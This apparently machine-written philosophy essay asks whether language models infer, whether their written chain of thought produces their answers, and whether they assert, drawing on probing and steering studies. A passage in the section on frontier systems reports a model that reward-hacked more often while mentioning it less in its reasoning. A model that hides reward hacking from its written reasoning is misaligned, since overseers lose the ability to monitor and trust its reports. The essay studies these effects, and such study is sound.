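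A rule is built into a system's architecture if, other things being equal, the system produces a representation that fits the rule's "then" part whenever it has one that fits the "if" part. "Other things being equal" allows only for interference from below the level of thought, such as limited memory or a neurological fault, or from another system that interrupts normal functioning. A wish that M were safe could not block the rule. The system does not need to represent the rule, so the rule is not another premise and Carroll's regress does not begin.

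A mind might have a rule built in but rarely follow it because it makes errors, and another might reach the right conclusions by association without having the rule. Success rates alone therefore cannot show whether a language model has such a rule. Researchers would also need to know why the model fails and what produces its correct answers.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast inference with association. Suppose a man eats a banana every morning and thinks about breakfast every evening. Eventually the thought "I will eat a banana tomorrow" may bring on the thought "I will eat something yellow tomorrow" out of habit, even though the first thought also gives him a reason to think the second. If he learned that he had been tricked and bananas are really red, he would stop inferring that they are yellow, but the first thought would still bring on the second by association. Only conditioning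 weakens an association, either through extinction, in which one item repeatedly occurs without the other, or through counterconditioning, which attaches an opposite value to it.

Reverberi and colleagues showed people a conditional of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds, then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to see it consciously. This made q easier for them to process. Flashing q did not make p easier to process, even though p had also appeared in the conditional. A rule for deriving q from p would predict this difference, but a simple association between p and q would not.

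Explicit taking can be added to an inference. A logician might reject the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" in her theory but still follow it in her own thinking. She would accept the premises and reach the conclusion, but reject the step between them. Other people would endorse that step, which makes it a "rich inferential transition" for them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define this endorsement as a disposition to think "p, therefore q". Unlike "if p then q", that thought commits the thinker to the truth of both p and q. The two lines about Ana with Frege's assertion signs differ in the same way.

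### Inference by resemblance

The philosopher Cameron Buckner sets a lower bar for inference. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) summarises his example of lions hunting giraffes. Lions usually avoid them because a giraffe's kick is dangerous, but a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed cannot kick. A lioness who has seen this before judges that the current scene resembles the earlier ones, and attacks.

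Buckner already counts this judgement of resemblance as an inference. He treats inference as a refined form of association and does not separate the two sharply. The lioness does more than react to the sight of a giraffe, because the same sight means danger in one setting and food in another. She can also infer badly. If a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe's legs, she makes the same judgement and gets kicked.

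Buckner presents his theory as an account of choosing actions, but Gottlieb and colleagues assume that it extends to forming beliefs, and they think he assumes this too. His theory is probably the easiest of these accounts for a language model to satisfy, since it requires neither logical rules nor thoughts about whether the premises support the conclusion. The model would still need to respond to the relevant resemblances, and a match between superficial features of two prompts might not be enough.

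### An argument that language models do not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that these systems make no inferences because they have no thoughts. Applied to language models in general, the argument has two premises:

If language models think, they are rational.

If language models think, they are not rational.

Therefore, language models do not think.

The argument is valid because, given its premises, models that think would be both rational and not rational. As Gottlieb and colleagues report it, a thinker is rational if it makes correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if the thinker's premises entail or confirm the conclusion.

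Stoljar and Zhang defend the upper premise by imagining a thinker whose beliefs never support the conclusions it draws. They think it would be better to say that this is not a thinker at all than to call it an extraordinarily irrational one. The premise allows for ordinary human error, and they claim only that it is true by and large.

The lower premise depends on what a model's beliefs would be about. Stoljar and Zhang hold that its evidence would concern statistical patterns among words. If the model concluded from such evidence that M is unsafe for Ana, it would be confusing words with things. It might instead draw correct conclusions about words, but then it would not be reasoning about Ana.

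This support for the lower premise is weak. It assumes that a system trained to predict words can have beliefs only about words, which is close to the redescription fallacy. A medical student who learned about kidneys entirely from books still has beliefs about kidneys. An opponent who thinks a model's internal states represent medicines and patients has no reason to grant the premise.

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the upper premise instead. A teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's homework does not conclude that the student made no inference. All three accounts of inference they consider (Boghossian's, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's, and Buckner's) allow for bad inferences. Anyone who is irrational makes bad inferences, and anyone who makes inferences is thinking, so if language models are irrational, they think.

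The example of the student, who gets most things right, shows that a stretch of bad reasoning is still thinking, but not quite that something could reason badly all the time. Stoljar and Zhang could accept the example and still say that a system whose conclusions never fit its evidence has no beliefs, and so nothing to call premises and conclusions. The disagreement is then about how much rationality we have to find in a system before crediting it with beliefs, and examples of single mistakes don't settle that.

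### A test for association

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that language models, if they think at all, probably associate rather than infer. Their test, adapted from a contrast drawn by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, is that a mental transition is probably associative if extinction or counterconditioning can directly change it and rational considerations cannot. In their example, someone vomits after eating lutefisk, a fish dish, and from then on feels sick at the smell of it, even after learning that the fish had been poisoned.

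They then consider four ways to change what a trained model does.

Continued pretraining gives the model more text to predict. A toy model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" seldom follows "sleep", gradually weakens the link. Gottlieb and colleagues classify this weakening as extinction.

Fine-tuning, a part of post-training, can use human ratings. If a model tends to tell users "that's a stupid question", low ratings will make that reply less likely. This has been compared to counterconditioning, with the low rating as the negative value.

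Someone can also change the output by raising the model's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, but this doesn't target any particular transition. It has been compared to wiring electrodes into a person's brain so that arithmetic makes her think of food, which would disrupt inferences and associations alike.

Conversation is the hard case. If a user shows a model the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7 and asks what goes with 4, the model will answer 9, apparently having found the rule y = 2x + 1. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks like real learning and not much like association. Correction by argument looks similar. A model told that the liver clears M may withdraw its conclusion about Ana after that one sentence, whereas extinguishing an association takes many repetitions.

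They nevertheless deny that conversation changes a model's transitions rationally. A rational intervention has to give the system a reason, and the system has to respond for that reason. They argue that nobody can respond for a reason without believing it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are standing states stored in its weights, which conversation doesn't change. They conclude that what the user writes can never become the model's own reason.

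This argument depends mostly on the claim about weights, which is doubtful. If the thinker is the model together with its context, then the user's correction does change the thinker's state. Gottlieb and colleagues say they hope it doesn't matter whether one means the underlying model or its many instances, but it matters for this step in their argument. The requirement of belief may also be too strict, since the lawyer who doubts her client's innocence still reasons from it.

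They also consider whether conversation could work rationally by directing a model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others. On the theory they discuss, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it. So we would need to know that the model infers before we could use its attention as evidence.

In-context correction counts against a purely associative view only if the model responds to the quality of the argument. A model that withdraws its conclusion when told that the liver clears M might also withdraw it when told that the tablets are blue. If it did, the user's disapproval would explain the change better than the reason given. The more reliably a model changes its conclusions in response to good objections but not bad ones, the harder it is to explain its behaviour by association alone.

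A more general objection is that the test divides association sharply from inference. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, a post on the Brains blog, rejects that division and proposes a continuum from merely causal transitions to a person's conscious reasoning in language. Buckner would presumably agree. Gottlieb and colleagues allow that the boundary may not be perfectly sharp but still conclude that language models fall on the associative side. On a continuum, a model could lie somewhere in the middle, and closer to inference in some tasks than in others.

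### Does success at reasoning show inference?

Many people will find all this unnecessary because they think success across a wide range of tasks already shows that a system infers, whatever happens inside it. Language models write working programs, play chess and solve unfamiliar problems, and AI systems prove new theorems. If a person did these things, nobody would ask whether she could infer. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work by Bubeck and colleagues, who found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, as an example of judging a system only by its inputs and outputs.

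They reply that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inferences itself. Human vision has to work out the distances and shapes of objects from ambiguous patterns of light. Psychologists often call this inference, but part of the visual system makes it, and the person who sees a chair has not herself inferred that it is there. Similarly, a component of a language model might make inferences that the model as a whole does not.

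The comparison is limited because a person who sees a chair cannot report the steps her visual system took, whereas a language model often writes its steps into the context, where the whole model then processes them. If those steps produce the answer, it is less plausible to attribute the inference to a hidden part of the model. The objection also matters more for Boghossian, who requires the person to do the reasoning, than for Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who leave open whether a built-in rule belongs to the thinker or to one of her subsystems.

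Success at reasoning is the most persuasive evidence of inference when the content is new. Associations link particular ideas, such as kidneys and danger, so a model that reasons correctly about invented words cannot be relying on learned links between those words. It probably responds to the form of the argument, but it might do so without the structured representations that a bare inferential transition requires. Gottlieb and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that transformers, the networks behind most language models, lack some features of such representations. Those studies predate today's much stronger models, so they provide little evidence about what current systems have learned.

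### What the accounts imply about Ana's medicine

When the system writes "Therefore M is not safe for Ana", Stoljar and Zhang's argument implies that no inference has occurred, because the system has no thoughts to infer from. Boghossian also excludes this step from the kind of inference he cares about, which makes the reasoner responsible for reasoning well or badly. He observes that people do not hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At best they blame the designers, builders or users, so the hospital will complain to the developer if the step about M is faulty.

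Smithies argues that a lack of responsibility does not show a lack of inference. He is discussing animals and toddlers, who act for good and bad reasons although nobody holds them responsible. On his view and McHugh and Way's, the assistant can infer C from A and B without representing that they support C. It must believe A and B, and those beliefs must produce its belief in C in the right way.

For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the step is an inference when the form of the two premises leads the system to C. A system that infers this way should be able to take the same step with unfamiliar drugs, or with gloves. A bare transition would not show that the system accepts C, because a pharmacist who only supposes A and B can make it too. A rich transition, in which the system is disposed to think "A and B, therefore C", would be better evidence, because such a system is not neutral about whether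 M is unsafe.

On Buckner's account, the system might infer that M is unsafe because Ana's case resembles others in which such drugs did harm. Her two years on M without trouble could then change that judgement, much as the sandy riverbed changes how the lioness judges a giraffe.

If Gottlieb and colleagues are right, the words about kidneys bring up the thought of danger through a learned link. Changing the first premise to "Every medicine cleared by the kidneys is safe for Ana" is one way to test for such a link. A system that follows the argument should now conclude that M is safe for her, while one that relies on the link may still call it unsafe.

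## Does the written reasoning produce the conclusion it ends with?

A system can write a valid derivation and still give its conclusion for some other reason. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Two doctors might both say that M is unsafe for Ana and cite the rule about medicines the kidneys clear. One worked out her answer from the rule. The other has distrusted M since a patient reacted badly to it, and he looked up the rule only when a colleague asked him for a reason. If a new trial refutes the rule, she will probably change her mind and he probably won't.

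Theories of inference, such as Boghossian's with its taking condition, try to say what basing a conclusion on reasons involves. Experiments on language models test only whether the written reasoning affected the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. They call reasoning post-hoc if the answer was fixed before the model wrote its reasons.

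### How researchers test what an answer depends on

Suppose a model writes thirty lines about Ana's medicines and then answers that M is unsafe. Researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations and apply it after line five. They can also cut the text off there and add the opening words of the final answer, so the model has to complete the answer immediately. If either method yields "unsafe", the other twenty-five lines may have contributed nothing to the answer.

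Probing and forced answering show when an answer becomes available, but researchers have to intervene to find out what the answer depends on. They can alter a step in the reasoning, for example by replacing "kidneys" with "liver" in line eight, and see whether the answer changes. They can also steer the model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations while it writes. If adding a pattern associated with "safe" reverses the answer, whatever the pattern represents has some influence on the answer.

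If researchers alter a step in a model's written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have detected the error. It may also have had two routes to the same answer, in which case the written steps contributed to the answer but the model could have reached it without them.

### Easy recall and hard problems

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and forced answers with what a reader could tell from the text. The study used DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, and GPT-OSS 120B, with about 120 billion. Both are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. All the questions were multiple choice with four options. Some came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond,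 a set of 198 graduate-level problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as the reader. It was shown the reasoning up to a given point and had to name the answer the writer was heading for. It was told not to solve the question itself, and not to name an answer while the writer was still going through the options.

On the recall questions, probes and forced answers predicted R1's final choice with high accuracy from the start, but the reader could do so only later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent from the first step, and this did not change. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative because it still reads like deliberation after the model has become confident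 of its answer.

On the hard problems, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise as the text gets longer:

performativity = average of | slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy |.

A value near zero means each extra stretch of text helps the probe and the reader about equally. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard problems. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference, with scores of 0.435 and 0.227, though its probe was also much less accurate on the hard problems.

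Changes of course in the text, such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", seem to be partly genuine. In 215 of 522 responses to recall questions, the probe on R1 started above 90 per cent and stayed there. Those responses had 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. However, Boppana and colleagues found that shifts in the probe did not consistently come before or after changes of course in the text.

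They also tested smaller models trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The probes predicted these models' answers less accurately at the start, and for the smallest model they began near chance. So a recall question that a large model can answer with almost no reasoning can require substantial reasoning from a small one.

### Changing the answer from inside

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests whether a model uses the information a probe reads by trying to change the model's answers through steering. The main experiments used five non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible or whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

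Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at that final colon, before the model had written a word. They averaged them separately for the questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

The more closely the activations for a new question point in the direction w, the more likely the model is to answer "yes". Cox and colleagues used this to predict the model's answers. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random "yes" case ranks above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions about sport, social conduct and anachronisms, the score was above 0.9 in all but one case. On logical deduction it was only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the accuracy of the largest model, Gemma 2 9B, from 65 to 90 per cent.

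Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations h at every token the model wrote:

h′ = h + αw.

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Steering reversed answers more often than adding a random pattern of the same size did, and the gap was widest in the larger models. The model's written reasoning often changed too. When one model was steered towards "yes" on a sentence about Lionel Messi, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. Without steering, it had started from a true premise and answered correctly. Cox and colleagues call inventing supporting premises in this way confabulation.

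In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, and then that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. The steering cannot have changed that answer through the stated premises, but it may have acted directly on the closing words, because Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its answer. Many other steered responses were incoherent, with false premises that did not support the conclusion either.

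Cox and colleagues also altered the reasoning itself. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. This shows that the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning, but the reasoning may still have had an effect when it was present. Replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer had a larger effect, changing between 52 and 78 per cent of answers on the anachronisms task. Cox and colleagues describe the original answer as "formed before the CoT [chain of thought] but held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning could still overturn it.

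The steering result did not carry over to GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. On anachronisms, its answers could be predicted before it began reasoning, with a score above 0.9, yet steering hardly changed them. An observer may therefore be able to read a model's answer from its activations before the reasoning begins, even though the pattern that predicts the answer has little effect on it.

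### How often the text and the answer are out of step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of nine open models one step at a time. The models had 7 to 32 billion weights and worked on seven sets of problems. Li and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into probabilities for the next token. They counted a model as committed at a step if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and then checked whether that answer had appeared in the text by that step.

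The commitment measure and the text agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps on average. Agreement varied by task, from 4 per cent for one model on a planning task to 92 per cent for another on general knowledge. The most common mismatch, making up 58.0 per cent of those detected, was a step in which the commitment measure barely moved.

Li and colleagues report that the committed answer never changed during such steps, but this adds little because they selected the steps for their lack of change. Replacing the text of those steps with other material was a better test. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did. Much of this text was therefore not needed to reach the answer.

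The 61.9 per cent figure is a rough measure of timing, not the share of reasoning that is faithful. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it cannot detect a model that commits early to a wrong one. It also counts the text as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appears, even if the model has only listed it as an option.

Written reasoning can also be useful without showing when the model reached its answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 solved 98.3 per cent of the planning problems, although its text matched its commitment at only a third of the steps. Across models and tasks, written reasoning tended to raise accuracy most where agreement was lowest, but much of that pattern came from the planning task.

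### When the answer contradicts the reasoning

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models school arithmetic problems and complete worked solutions. Every step was correct, but the last line read "The answer is" followed by a wrong number. Qwen 2.5-3B, with 3 billion weights, repeated the wrong number 63 per cent of the time. The rate was 98 to 100 per cent for three models with 7 billion weights, 30 per cent for Phi-4, which has 14 billion, and 1 per cent for Qwen 2.5-32B.

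The wording explains part of that decline, because Garcia used a more forceful closing line for some of the smaller models. But the decline is still steep with the ordinary line. The Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights followed the wrong number 59 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the 14 billion model and 1 per cent for the 32 billion model.

Garcia's results also cast doubt on experiments that alter steps. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution cut the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 points once Garcia had removed the line stating the answer. The model had mainly been relying on that line, so the 76-point drop does not show that the final steps matter most. When the steps were wrong but the closing line was right, the model gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time.

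Yet the steps mattered when the models wrote their own solutions. Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B at various points in its solutions and asked for its answer. The model was right 2 per cent of the time after one step, 27 per cent after three and 56 per cent after the full solution. On these problems it evidently worked towards its conclusion as it wrote, even though a wrong closing line could later outweigh correct steps.

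Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found the opposite mismatch, in which a correct answer follows mistaken reasoning. They planted a mistake such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In one case the mistake carried through to a total of $20 at the end of the reasoning, but the final answer gave the correct figure, $18. Three models trained to imitate R1, with 8 to 32 billion weights, gave the correct answer without openly correcting the mistake on 55 to 78 per cent of school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-4B did so on 20 per cent, and openly corrected the mistake on 43 per cent.

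Phan and colleagues think the models detect the mistake internally without writing that they have. To check two other explanations, they tested the models on newly written problems, which the models could not have memorised, and hid the question so that the models had only their corrupted reasoning to work from. Silent recovery persisted in both tests. Even with the question hidden, a model could perhaps have redone the sum from numbers still in the text, without detecting any mistake.

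When no mistake was planted, models reached a right answer after wrong reasoning in at most 1.9 per cent of runs. That figure is low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned wrongly on 17.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems and still answered about one in nine of those correctly. Even that recovery rate can't be compared fairly with the rate for planted mistakes, because a model's own mistakes tend to occur on problems it finds difficult.

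A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 followed Garcia's wrong closing line 98 per cent of the time, while similar models in the other experiment abandoned their wrong totals. A likely reason is that Garcia supplied an entire solution with the wrong number at the end, whereas the models that recovered had written most of their reasoning themselves and then wrote a new reply. In both experiments, the final answer did not follow from the steps. If a prescribing assistant reasoned that "M is safe for Ana" and then told her carer that M was unsafe, the carer could not use the reasoning to find out why.

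### What carries over to frontier systems

The models whose reasoning these experiments tested are all weaker than today's best systems, and only R1 and GPT-OSS 120B have more than about 32 billion weights. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, so outside researchers cannot repeat most of this work on closed models. A stronger model can answer more questions without reasoning, which makes more of its text dispensable on any given question. But people also give stronger systems harder problems, and on hard problems R1's text and its answer developed together. The wrong closing line in Garcia's experiment had almost no effect at 32 billion weights, so there is little reason to expect much larger models to have that weakness.

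Training can also change how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

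Ordinary training may change what the words in a model's written reasoning mean. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the reasoning looks like. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training sets no limit on how far the written reasoning can drift from ordinary language. In their example, a small model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The proof shows that drift is possible, but not how far a particular system has drifted. Where drift has occurred, a person may misread even reasoning that does produce the answer, because "suppose" or "therefore" may no longer have its usual meaning.

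### Does an early answer show an early belief?

Boppana and colleagues say their probes detect the model's belief, which would mean that R1 believed the answer was B before it claimed to need to recall the term. But they trained the probes to predict the final answer, and a good prediction of what someone will conclude is not evidence that she has already concluded it. For example, a colleague who knows Ana's doctor well may predict, before the doctor has opened the file, that she will call M unsafe. Cox and colleagues similarly say that their own probes probably detect general concepts, such as "implausible", from which an observer can work out the answer, rather than a representation of the answer itself.

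Forced answering has a different weakness. A model made to answer partway through its reasoning will give some answer, and that answer may match its final one even if the model had not yet settled on it.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that many early answers are only provisional. In five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights, between 41 and 52 per cent of the reasoning came after the model had reached its final answer. Someone must already know the final answer to identify that point, so almost half the text looks superfluous only in hindsight.

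Min and colleagues also tested a rule that stops the reasoning once successive trial answers agree, which requires no such hindsight. With this rule, Qwen3-30B's average accuracy fell from 81.7 to 23.2 per cent, and on two sets of competition mathematics problems it fell from 83.3 per cent to zero. Most of the answers that looked stable were wrong, and further reasoning would have corrected many of them.

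High confidence is a better sign than agreement. Boppana and colleagues could stop R1 on recall questions when the probe reached 95 per cent confidence, which saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. Further reasoning would rarely have improved those answers. But confident answers can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached 90 per cent confidence in an answer that is correct only in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

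When R1 changed its mind about Python, it may have been revising a judgement it had already made, since people also reopen questions they have settled. But the evidence also fits a strong leaning that never became a judgement. On easy recall questions, early decoding gives good reason to think that the later text did not produce the answer. It gives weaker reason to say that the model already believed the answer, because that also depends on what a belief is.

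### Can a system stand behind a conclusion it justified afterwards?

People often accept a conclusion first and find reasons for it later. Mathematicians are sometimes sure of a theorem for years before they can prove it. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that M is wrong for Ana and work out why only when she has to explain it in the notes. She still stands behind her conclusion. Endorsing a claim means presenting it as true, relying on it, and defending or withdrawing it under challenge, and she can do all of this whatever first led her to it.

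The basis of a conclusion can also change. The doctor who distrusted M because of one patient might read the trials and come to rely on them. If he would now change his mind after learning that the trials had been retracted, his conclusion rests on them, even though it began with the patient. Boghossian objects that a reason must have had its effect when the belief was formed. This still counts against the claim that the doctor originally inferred his conclusion from the trials, but it doesn't show that he fails to endorse the conclusion now.

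Post-hoc reasoning can be sensible. Cox and colleagues point out that a model with limited computing power gains little by re-deriving an answer it is already confident in. If it makes a mistake partway through its reasoning, it may do better to return to its first answer than to continue from the mistake.

How a model responds to contrary reasoning is therefore more relevant to endorsement than whether its answer came before or after its reasons. The small models that Cox and colleagues tested usually kept their answers when the reasoning was removed, but often changed them when it was replaced with contrary reasoning. At least some of them were probably responding to the content of that reasoning. Models of similar size in Garcia's experiment also adopted a wrong number given without any argument, but Cox and colleagues kept the implied answer out of the substituted reasoning, so their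 models could not simply copy it.

Confabulation raises a different problem, because a system can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument it gives for it. The steered model wrote that Messi is a basketball player only when it needed a premise for "yes", so that sentence is poor evidence of what the model accepts about Messi. Similarly, a prescribing assistant might correctly conclude that M is unsafe for Ana, and rely on this in every later prescription, while supporting it with an invented claim that the kidneys clear M. This would not harm Ana, but if her carer repeated the claim to another patient with weak kidneys, that patient might stop taking M even though it was safe for them.

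## When does stating a conclusion count as asserting it?

A speaker who asserts a claim presents it as true and takes responsibility for it. Ana's carer, who repeated the invented claim about M and the kidneys, assumed that the prescribing assistant had done both. When she learns that the claim is false, she will think the assistant misled her and expect somebody to correct it. She would have no such complaint if a character in a hospital drama had made the claim. Whether her complaint is justified when a machine made it depends on what assertion requires.

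The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main accounts of assertion. Three matter most for machines: that an assertion expresses a belief, that a distinctive rule governs it, and that it creates a commitment.

### Beliefs, rules and commitments

The view that assertion expresses belief goes back at least to Kant, but lies are an obvious problem for it. A salesman who tells Ana that M is safe while believing the opposite has still asserted that M is safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a solution by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, who hold that a speaker expresses a belief if she intends her hearer to take her words as a reason to think she has it. A liar can intend this too, but the speaker still needs intentions about what the hearer will think.

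The English philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining but I don't believe that it is raining" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. This is some of the best evidence for a link between asserting and believing. A chatbot that writes "M is not safe for Ana, but as an AI I have no beliefs" comes close to Moore's sentence. If the disclaimer is true, and only something capable of belief can assert, the chatbot has passed on information about M without asserting it.

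The British philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed instead that a single rule defines assertion:

One must: assert p only if one knows p.

Rival rules replace knowledge with truth, justification or belief. Suppose a doctor has excellent evidence that M is unsafe for Ana and says so, but M is safe. She has followed the belief and justification rules but broken the truth and knowledge rules. The knowledge rule is stricter than any threshold of probability. Someone who tells a friend "your lottery ticket has lost" based only on the odds seems to have said more than she was entitled to. An assistant that gives C a probability of 0.85 should therefore write that M is probably unsafe, not that it is unsafe. Williamson's assumption that there is only one such rule is controversial. Keith DeRose calls it "little more than an item of faith" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement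 to Assertion*).

A statement can break the rule for assertion and still be an assertion, just as a foul is still part of a football match. So the fact that chatbots state falsehoods does not show that they assert nothing. They make assertions only if the rule applies to them, just as people kicking a ball are playing football only if the rules of football are in force.

The commitment view can count lies as assertions, because a liar is as committed to her words as an honest speaker is. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared asserting to swearing an oath before a notary, which exposes the speaker to penalties if the claim is false. John MacFarlane divides the commitment into three parts. The speaker must withdraw the claim if someone shows it is false, justify it if someone challenges it, and take responsibility if others act on it and it turns out to be false.

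### Keeping score on medicine M

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, treats conversation as a game in which each participant keeps a score for all the others. The score records a speaker's commitments, which are the claims she is bound to, and her entitlements, which are the commitments she has a right to. When she asserts a claim, she commits herself to it and to what follows from it, much as on Levi's account. Her hearers normally treat her as entitled to the claim until someone raises a good objection. They may also repeat it and refer any challenge back to her.

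Suppose a pharmacist keeps score while talking to the prescribing assistant. A is again the rule that no medicine cleared by the kidneys is safe for Ana, B is the claim that the kidneys clear M, and C is the conclusion that M is unsafe for her.

| After this move | The assistant is committed to | The assistant is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant states A and B and concludes C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
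| The pharmacist cites a handbook entry that the liver clears M | A, B, C | A |
| The assistant withdraws B | A, C | A |
| The assistant withdraws C | A | A |

The pharmacist's objection removes the assistant's entitlement to B, and therefore to C, which rested on B. The assistant is still committed to both claims. It could regain both entitlements by citing a newer study that the pharmacist accepts. If it withdraws B instead, it is still committed to C, because it stated C outright and has not withdrawn it.

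Participants can also keep different scores. If Ana's carer left the room after the assistant's opening statement, C is still on the carer's score with full entitlement. She will repeat C to others and refer anyone who doubts it to the assistant.

### Function and sanction

Language models can produce the words for every move in this game. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) count this among the reasons to take machine assertion seriously, because a chatbot, unlike a clock or a recorded message, defends, explains and retracts its statements. Chatbots also seem to use words for different purposes. People worry when a chatbot invents facts in answer to a question but not when it invents them for a story, so they already distinguish its statements from its fictions. Informing people is also arguably part of what chatbots are for.

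In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if it produces outputs with a descriptive function, which means roughly that the outputs' function is to be true or informative. A base model doesn't meet this requirement because its outputs function only as probable continuations. A model that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for keeping to its sources, may meet it.

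Butlin and Viebahn also require that the agents an entity interacts with can sanction it, since assertion is a social practice with norms. As Williams and Bayne report the argument, this has three conditions:

- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users keep track of how reliable chatbots are, and human ratings shape chatbots during post-training, so current systems may meet the conditions about tracking and sensitivity. Butlin and Viebahn think these systems fail the condition about harm. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, but nobody would say that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. Nothing is bad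 for a thermometer, because it has no interests. They suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

One objection is that a dying woman who tells her nurse where she hid the family silver asserts something, although losing credibility can no longer hurt her. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that she has been open to sanction all her life, and that they require only the capacity to be sanctioned. This reply keeps the requirement, but it also shows that the threat of a sanction need not be what makes a particular statement an assertion.

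### Memory and retraining

A chatbot without memory is a poor target for sanctions. A user who catches it in a mistake can distrust the rest of the conversation, but the next one begins with no record of the mistake. Many systems now keep notes between sessions. A prescribing assistant might record that a pharmacist corrected it about M, and look up how the body clears a drug before answering her again. Its behavior would then depend on its standing with a particular person. But a thermometer could also be built to record who pressed its button, so memory alone does not meet the condition about harm.

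Memory matters more when the system has something to lose. Suppose the hospital lets the assistant send recommendations without review only while its error rate stays low. The assistant has the goal of getting patients treated quickly, and it checks its claims about M more carefully because an error would end this permission. Losing credibility would then frustrate a goal that the assistant plans for. The pharmacist can therefore sanction the assistant if pursuing a goal in this way counts as caring about something, but not if caring requires feelings, however much the assistant remembers. The example also implies that a system with the same weights might be able to assert in one deployment and not in another.

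Retraining on feedback looks more like punishment but fits the requirement less well. Developers adjust the weights in response to low ratings only after the conversation that misled Ana's carer is over, and the adjustment affects only later conversations with other people. Retraining also tends to make a system more reliable, as recalibration does for the thermometer. It would be a sanction only if the system had an interest in avoiding it.

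### Meaning and other minds

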